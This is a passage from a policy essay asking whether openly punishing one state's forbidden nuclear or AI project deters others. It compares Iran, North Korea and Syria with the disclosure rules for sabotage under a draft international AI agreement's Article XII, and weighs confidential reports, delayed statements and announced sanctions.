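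In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, Ray Takeyh expects the strikes to delay Iran's programme without ending it and thinks they may push Iran to conceal it. So far there is more evidence that Iran is keeping inspectors out than that it is rushing to build a bomb, but a government that wanted to rush would also start by keeping inspectors out.

Of the other governments, North Korea's has reacted most clearly. In March 2026 Kim Jong Un told its parliament that present events proved North Korea right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk" about giving up its weapons, according to Ripley's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision*. He did not name Iran. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) notes that he left open the possibility of peaceful coexistence with Washington. A revised constitution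 put nuclear weapons at the centre of the country's defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*. In June Kim said the country would exercise its position as a nuclear state, according to The Express Tribune's *North Korea's Kim says country will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026).

North Korea did not change course. Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean specialist, told DW that the war had reinforced an argument Pyongyang had long made. North Korea is also a poor test of whether punishing one government deters others, because it has had the bomb for twenty years and it is too late to deter it from starting to build one.

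The governments that matter here are those that could build a bomb but have not. *How Trump Made the World Go Nuclear* (Day, 2026) quotes Rosemary Kelanic, a Middle East specialist, who says the clear lesson for countries unfriendly to the United States is to "get a nuclear weapon". The article appeared in a magazine that had opposed the war, and Kelanic was describing what governments should be expected to conclude. Eighteen months is too short to see whether they have, and a secret programme begun in response to the strikes would probably still be secret.

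Her wording also points to a problem with the example. In 2026 the United States wanted to change Iran's regime as well as prevent it from getting a bomb, and in 2018 it had left a nuclear deal that Iran was keeping. A foreign ministry could reasonably conclude that the United States attacked Iran for being an enemy. It would then think a government's risk of attack depends on its relations with the United States, not on whether it keeps the rule.

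Some potential nuclear powers have pointed to their rivals' weapons, rather than the punishment of other states, as a reason they might build their own. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran gets a working nuclear weapon, and South Korea's president said in early 2023 that his country might build its own if the North Korean threat grew. Horschig quotes both. In April 2023 the United States responded to South Korea's concern by agreeing to closer nuclear consultation and promising a submarine visit.

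An attack that kept Iran from getting the bomb would remove a reason for Saudi Arabia to build one, whether or not it also frightened the Saudis. From outside, this would look the same as deterrence, but it would not depend on publicity in the same way, because the Saudis' concern is whether Iran has a weapon. Likewise, an enforcer that secretly ended a forbidden AI project would reassure any rival that knew about the project and could see that it had failed.

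### Comply, hide better or finish faster

A government that learns another was punished may comply, hide its own project better, or try to finish it before anyone can intervene. Its choice depends partly on how it thinks the punished government was caught.

For example, the dissenting government from earlier values a successful project at 12, holding back at 10 and a ruined project at 7. Suppose that hiding and rushing each lower its payoff by 1 compared with an ordinary attempt, whatever happens afterwards.

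| What the onlooker believes | Risk of ruin if it hides | Risk of ruin if it rushes | Value of complying | Value of hiding | Value of rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer finds hidden projects, and its own is years from completion | 60% | 80% | **10** | 8 | 7 |
| The enforcer misses most hidden projects | 10% | 80% | 10 | **10.5** | 7 |
| Its project is nearly finished | 60% | 10% | 10 | 8 | **10.5** |
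| As in the first row, but a state that complies has an even chance of suffering an attack that costs it 5 | 60% | 80% | 7.5 | **8** | 7 |

Libya in 2003 was close to the first row, because others had found its shipment and it was still far from a weapon. Syria acted as if it were in the second row, and North Korea was probably in the third. A suspicious government might conclude from Iraq in 2003 or Libya in 2011 that obedience no longer protects it, which would put it in the last row. It would fear punishment as much as a government in the first row but violate the rule anyway.

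AI would change some of these conditions. A state could hide a training run more easily as the necessary computation falls, but it would still have to hide its chips and their power supply. Rushing would protect a state less if its violation were small, because a model slightly above the limit would not deter an attack as a nuclear weapon does. But a finished model is easy to copy, and once copies exist in several places, sabotaging the data centre that trained it achieves very little. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence would have the strongest reason to rush, because success might leave no one able to stop it.

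Publicity can therefore backfire even when onlookers pay close attention. Suppose ten governments are each about to start a forbidden project, and the enforcer can stop 90 per cent of ordinary projects but only 60 per cent of well-hidden ones. If it punishes in secret, all ten make ordinary attempts and one succeeds on average. If it punishes in public, some give up and the rest learn to hide. If seven give up, the remaining three produce 1.2 successes on average, more than under secrecy. Publicity reduces the number of successes only if at least eight give up. If the enforcer could stop 80 per cent of hidden projects, six would be enough.

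This calculation overstates the case for secrecy, since governments can learn how to hide violations in other ways, and the targets of secret sabotage may learn too. An enforcer can also reveal that it punished a violation without revealing how it found out. But Osirak and the attacks on Iran suggest that states often respond to force by concealing their work. Concealment is much less useful against sanctions on chips, because a state that has lost its supplier cannot get the chips back by hiding. Other governments therefore have more reason to comply when the penalty is losing something they need than when it depends on what an enforcer can find.

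### What would settle the matter

Counting cases will not be enough to show whether punishing one government deters others, because very few governments ever consider a forbidden weapon. Suppose half of those that do would give it up anyway, and that openly punishing another government raises the share to 70 per cent. Out of ten such governments, about seven would be expected to give up. But even if the punishment had no effect, there would be a 17 per cent chance that seven or more gave up. It would take about forty governments to bring the chance of seeing a 70 per cent share without any effect below 1 per cent, and fewer than that have ever considered such a weapon.

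Records of what leaders said in private would be better evidence, and the most useful ones come from governments that have fallen. American forces captured Saddam Hussein's files in 2003, and historians have since used them to study what he wanted from a bomb. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. If its papers on the reactor survive, they could show whether Syrian officials discussed Osirak before they began, and whether they talked about the chance of an attack or only about avoiding discovery. If they weighed the risk of attack and went ahead, that would suggest the example was too weak. Evidence that they took Osirak as a lesson in how to hide a reactor would support the worry about publicity.

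The next evidence will come from how Iran's neighbours respond. They all learned of the strikes at the same time, and most have some dealings with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If they mainly concluded that it is safer to comply, more of them should accept stricter inspections and drop plans to enrich uranium. If they concluded that it is safer to hide, they should resist inspectors and build underground, as Iran did. It would be hard to distinguish a government that had decided to finish faster from one that was hiding, until it tested a weapon or somebody stopped it. To tell fear from other motives, researchers would also need to compare governments that expect American protection with those that expect American hostility, since the same strike may deter one group and alarm the other.

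## How much could an AI agreement disclose about its own enforcement?

An enforcer has options between publicizing an act of sabotage and hiding it completely. It can tell only some governments, tell everybody a year later, or reveal whom it attacked and why but not how. With well-chosen disclosure rules, an agreement might keep most of the deterrence that publicity brings without exposing the enforcer's spies and methods.

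*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that to be deterred, states would have to believe that somebody will detect a violation and that consequences will follow. The paper acknowledges that leaders may hesitate to take drastic enforcement action, but argues that those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against other countries' developers. That is a reason to expect punishment, but it doesn't give outside observers anything they can check.

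### What Article XII allows and requires

MIRI's draft agreement uses the term *Protective Actions* for sabotage, seizure and force against forbidden projects, and sets rules for them in Article XII. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still considered it an open question whether an agreement should include red lines and deterrence. By November they had helped write the MIRI draft, which includes both.

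Under Article XII, a member may act when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, whether or not a member, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. The permitted means include cyber operations to sabotage development, seizure of chips and military attacks on hardware. Except in emergencies, the member must first try gentler measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be a pretext for conquest or regime change.

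The enforcer must also publish a statement about each action. The statement explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and commits the enforcer to stopping once the target meets stated conditions. Other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, reviews every action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring of the state responsible, take away some of its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it.

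Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. They state it explicitly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and that deterrence works better when governments are clear about the incentives. Writing the threat down also let them add safeguards against its misuse. They want force to remain available so that the agreement holds even against leaders who, like those of the dissenting government described earlier, wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence.

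Like any announced threat, the agreement's text would make the rule and the penalty known, but it could not show that anyone had used the penalty or was able to.

### "As soon as security permits"

The public statement is due "at initiation or as soon as security permits". The permitted delay matters little for a missile strike, which everybody can see, but it could matter a great deal for sabotage. Article XII does not define security, set a latest date, or name anyone to decide when security permits a statement, so in practice the enforcer would decide.

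If "security" means only the safety of the operation while it is under way, the statement would follow soon after the operation ended. The statement might never appear if "security" also covers an informant who still works at the laboratory, or a method the enforcer hopes to use again.

The broad reading fits badly with the rest of the article. The statement tells the target what it must do to end the attack, and a target whose engineers mistake the sabotage for a bug cannot knowingly meet those conditions. The promise of no reprisals also covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the statement is one of them. A member that discovered unannounced sabotage of its project could therefore argue that it was free to retaliate. The enforcer would reply that security did not yet permit a statement, and the text would not settle the dispute. This uncertainty gives an enforcer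 some reason to publish, at least when the target is a member, since states outside the agreement have not promised to refrain from reprisals.

An enforcer could announce that it had acted against a training run above 10^24 FLOP at a named data centre, and that it would stop once inspectors confirmed the run was over, without revealing its evidence or method. The engineers there would still learn that the fault in their machines was sabotage, and would start looking for how the enforcer got in.

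Suppose that five governments are each considering a forbidden project. If the enforcer says nothing, it deters none of them and ruins 80 per cent of the projects, so one succeeds on average. Suppose that when it publishes the target and the reason for its sabotage, two governments give up and the other three protect themselves better. It then ruins only 70 per cent of the remaining three projects, and an average of 0.9 succeed. If it also published its method and could then ruin only 40 per cent of the three, the average would rise to 1.8. On these figures, publishing the target and the reason slightly reduces the number of successful projects, but also publishing the method makes it much higher than if the enforcer had said nothing.

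### Who would check the enforcer

The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. If one sabotaged the other's project, the only members deciding the case would be the accused and the victim.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a wider audience. Its Council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and decides most matters by majority. Its *Article XII* also requires the Council to report on each review to a conference of all the treaty's members.

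The November draft leaves out the conference and the report. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer states have to approve changes, and a small Council would also leak less. But the other members, some of which may be tempted to cheat, would no longer have a right to hear what the Council concluded. The Council could still invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

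A member that suspected sabotage could use the draft's dispute procedure. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If it was responsible, it would then have to admit the operation or lie to its partners, and lying to them would do it more harm than refusing to comment in the press. The procedure would not help a member that suspected only a bug.

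### Four arrangements

An agreement could require any of the following. The second column describes members that might be tempted to cheat, and the third describes states that never joined.

| Arrangement | What would-be violators inside learn | What would-be violators outside learn | What the enforcer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement | The written penalty, and whatever their spies pick up | The same | Little danger to sources or methods. Retaliation only if the target finds out, but with no legal cover if it does |
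| Confidential report to members | The violation, the punishment and the reason, soon after the act | The written penalty and rumours | A leak could expose a source. Methods stay fairly safe if the report omits them. A target that is a member reads the report and may retaliate |
| Delayed public statement | The violation, the punishment and the reason, but too late for some decisions | The same | Time to move sources and replace methods, and for tempers to cool. Early exposure would look like a cover-up |
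| Immediate public statement | The violation, the punishment and the reason, at once | The same | The target hunts for the informant and the flaw, and its public may demand retaliation |

The harm from delay depends on how soon other governments will decide. Suppose six are considering a forbidden project, and each is equally likely to decide at any point in the coming year. A statement two months after the sabotage would reach about five of them before they decide. A statement after seven and a half months, the time the United States took to explain the bombing in Syria, would reach about two.

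An enforcer could publish totals instead of individual cases, for example by announcing once a year that the coalition had confirmed two violations and stopped both. The onlooker in the earlier table, which began by expecting one violation in five to be punished, would then have the same evidence as if it had watched two open punishments, and would not break the agreement. The announcement would not name any data centre, but with so few violators, a government whose project had failed that year would probably guess that it was one of the two. Other governments would also have to trust the figures, so somebody other than the enforcer would need to check them.

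### The duty to report self-defence

Article XII bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. It is doubtful that a training run could justify force under Article 51, which refers to an armed attack. But Article 51 also requires states to report acts of self-defence "immediately" to the Security Council, so there is a long record of how governments treat a duty to disclose their own use of force.

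Green (2015), in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions*, collected the reports that states made under Article 51 from 1998 to 2013. There were 200, but 103 were near-identical complaints from Iraq about its airspace. The other 97 averaged about five to ten in most years. Green compared the reports with estimates of how often states claimed self-defence and concluded that states now report most such actions, which they rarely did during the Cold War. He thinks the causes included a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that stressed the duty to report, and renewed confidence in the Security Council after the Cold War. Governments can therefore get into the habit of reporting if others seem to care whether they do.

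The habit of reporting self-defence to the Security Council is much weaker among the states whose reports an AI agreement would need most. The Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, sent only six of the 97 reports, though Green warns against reading too much into this. Kenya promised to report its 2011 operation in Somalia and never did. Reports can also be slow. *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) notes that the United States took two weeks to report destroying an Iranian drone. It also quotes an Israeli army chief who said in January 2019 that Israel had hit Iranian targets and Iran's allies in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility.

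These governments lose little by staying silent. Green concludes that failing to report an act of self-defence does not by itself make it unlawful. Green therefore rejects some lawyers' argument that covert self-defence must be illegal because a state cannot act covertly and officially report the act at the same time. If states treated Article XII in the same way, they could always use its reference to security as an excuse.

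The reports that do arrive get little attention. The Security Council has no regular practice of reviewing them, and Mexico's representative wondered whether it did anything beyond acting as "a filing office". Green describes a circle in which reports go unused because they are short, which gives states little reason to write longer ones. More detailed reports tend to come after the fighting has stopped, when states have less to hide. Cambodia and Thailand, for example, each described their border clashes of October 2008 afterward.

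This suggests that an immediate statement under Article XII would contain very little detail, while a later one could contain more. But a short statement may be enough for deterrence, because other states mainly need to know that there was a violation and that somebody punished the violator for it. Lawyers would need more detail to judge whether the attack was proportionate.

Article XII improves on the Charter by requiring the Council to review every action. It would be stronger with a deadline, such as 90 days, that only the Council could extend. Brazil has proposed that the Security Council list all Article 51 letters on its website. An AI agreement could keep a similar public register, which would make missing entries easier to notice.

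Some states send one open-ended letter and treat it as covering whatever they do afterwards, a practice Guatemala and others have complained about. An enforcer could try the same with a single statement about "ongoing operations against forbidden projects". Article XII makes this harder by requiring the statement to identify specific activities and assets.

### Telling members in confidence

A confidential report might inform the other members without making the information public. The International Atomic Energy Agency has handled secret information in this way for decades. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, consider a government that wants to expose a violation but fears revealing how it found out. An international body can analyse the evidence and act on it without circulating it widely. They tested this with new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency,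 and with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The fall in suspected facilities suggests that secret evidence can support a rule without being published. Governments may have become more afraid of being caught, or inspectors may have stopped more projects early. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise thinks that sharing intelligence is risky for spy agencies and inspectors but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

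Scher and colleagues build on the same experience. Their draft sets up a division to receive intelligence from members and keep it confidential, though members would not have to share any. They point out that the nuclear agency's staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

The evidence from the nuclear agency concerns intelligence about other states' violations. A government that reports its own sabotage admits to an attack and gives its partners a secret they could use against it, so it would probably share less readily, however well the information was protected. To reduce this risk, the enforcer could report only to the technical body that runs the inspections. That body could then tell the members that a state had exceeded the limit, that a Protective Action had followed, and that the project was over, without naming the enforcer. Based on Libicki's argument about anonymous retaliation,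 this should preserve most of the deterrence. The announcement would also give the reason for the sabotage, which foreign spies are likely to miss.

The November draft would make it difficult to report sabotage in confidence, because the technical body has to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If the United States sabotaged a secret Chinese project and reported the sabotage to the body, China would read the report. Confidential reporting works better when the target is a third country, and best when that country is not a member.

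Confidential reports also become harder to keep secret as the agreement gains members. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance that it gets out is 10 per cent with two members, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty. A confidential report to fifty governments would therefore probably become public, at a time nobody controls. That may not be bad for deterrence, since states outside the agreement would also hear of the punishment. But an enforcer that expected a leak would leave out anything it needed to keep secret, and might prefer not to report at all.

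Confidentiality also creates political problems. Carnegie and Carson warn that it gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the international body and conflicts with the ideal of transparency. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade changing how the nuclear agency inspects countries without explaining the changes even to its member states. In an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing would supply most of the evidence, so few other members could check their claim that an act of sabotage had been justified.

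### Penalties announced in advance

All four arrangements try to achieve general deterrence through sabotage, but an agreement could instead use penalties that are easier to show. One proposal does this with a coalition of middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence and do not want anybody else to win it. The coalition would take effect once its members made up at least 20 per cent of the world's economy and 20 per cent of its population, whether or not the superpowers had joined.

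The coalition would publish a list of red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. Members would limit AI trade with outsiders from the start. As a country went further with dangerous research, they would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut it off economically. In extreme cases they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. All the members would act together, so the target would have no single country to retaliate against.

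An agreement could adopt this list and keep covert sabotage for stopping projects that go ahead anyway. Sanctions suit deterrence because everyone can see them and because, unlike cyberattacks, they don't become less effective with use. Miller's work on nuclear programmes gives some evidence that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on the countries making it.

Suppose five governments are considering a forbidden project and none believes it will be sabotaged. Four are like the dissenting government, which values success at 12 and holding back at 10. The fifth differs only in valuing success at 16. If the enforcer relies on secret sabotage that ruins 80 per cent of projects, all five try and one succeeds on average. If the agreement also announces sanctions that would lower the value of violating by 3, and each government sees an 80 per cent chance of suffering them, violating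 is worth 9.6 to the first four and 13.6 to the fifth. The four hold back, and the fifth tries with a one-in-five chance of success. The average number of successes falls from 1 to 0.2 without the enforcer disclosing anything about its sabotage.

The sanctions would have to cost the fifth government more than 7.5 to deter it, and no sanction may be enough to deter some governments. The coalition proposal concedes that a superpower confident of reaching superintelligence might accept even complete economic isolation. A superpower could also offer coalition members favourable terms, one at a time, to leave.

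Open sanctions can make later secret sabotage harder by revealing to the violator that its project has been found. Article XII calls for members to try sanctions first, which may give the violator time to move its chips, search for informants and tighten security before any sabotage begins. An enforcer could prepare the sabotage before announcing the sanctions, or use the emergency exception, though enforcers would then tend to use the exception routinely.

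Other governments may still credit the sanctions for damage that sabotage caused, but that does little harm here, because the sanctions are meant to be the deterrent. Governments that think an embargo wrecked a project will fear embargoes more.

### Which arrangement answers which objection

The public statements fully answer Bentham's objection that a punishment nobody sees deters nobody else, because they also reach states outside the agreement, which include some of the likeliest violators and have no right to confidential reports. Announced sanctions answer it too, with less risk of exposing the enforcer's methods. A written penalty whose use is never acknowledged tells states the rule but doesn't show them that violators are punished.

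Gartzke and Lindsay object that cyberweapons lose their value when shown, but this is mainly an argument against revealing methods. Any of the arrangements can keep methods secret, provided the engineers do not find the flaw once they know to look. Delaying disclosure gives the enforcer time to develop another method.

If, as some think, capable governments find out about an attack anyway, a confidential report still gives them the reason for it and lets members without large spy agencies learn of it. Companies learn nothing from the report.

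The strongest case for silence is that news of a violation can lead other states to copy it. While the forbidden project continues, no public statement can fully remove that risk, and neither can sanctions, since a coalition cannot punish a country openly without naming its offence. The enforcer should therefore tell the Council but make no public statement until inspectors confirm that the project has ended. Tying publication to the end of the project would let outsiders check whether the enforcer had published "as soon as security permits", but the rule would also need a final deadline, because some projects would never fully end.

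A delayed statement is less likely than an immediate one to start a war between the enforcer and its target, as the months of silence over Syria's reactor suggest. Members' promise not to take reprisals lowers that risk somewhat. An agreement could also require the enforcer to tell the target privately before anyone else, which would let the target give up without public humiliation.

All these answers assume that the violator is neither the United States nor China. Either of them could probably block the Council's findings, could read the confidential reports, and might be able to withstand the sanctions. An immediate statement would still reach other governments, but it would come from the state with the most to gain from accusing its rival, and nobody else could inspect the project.
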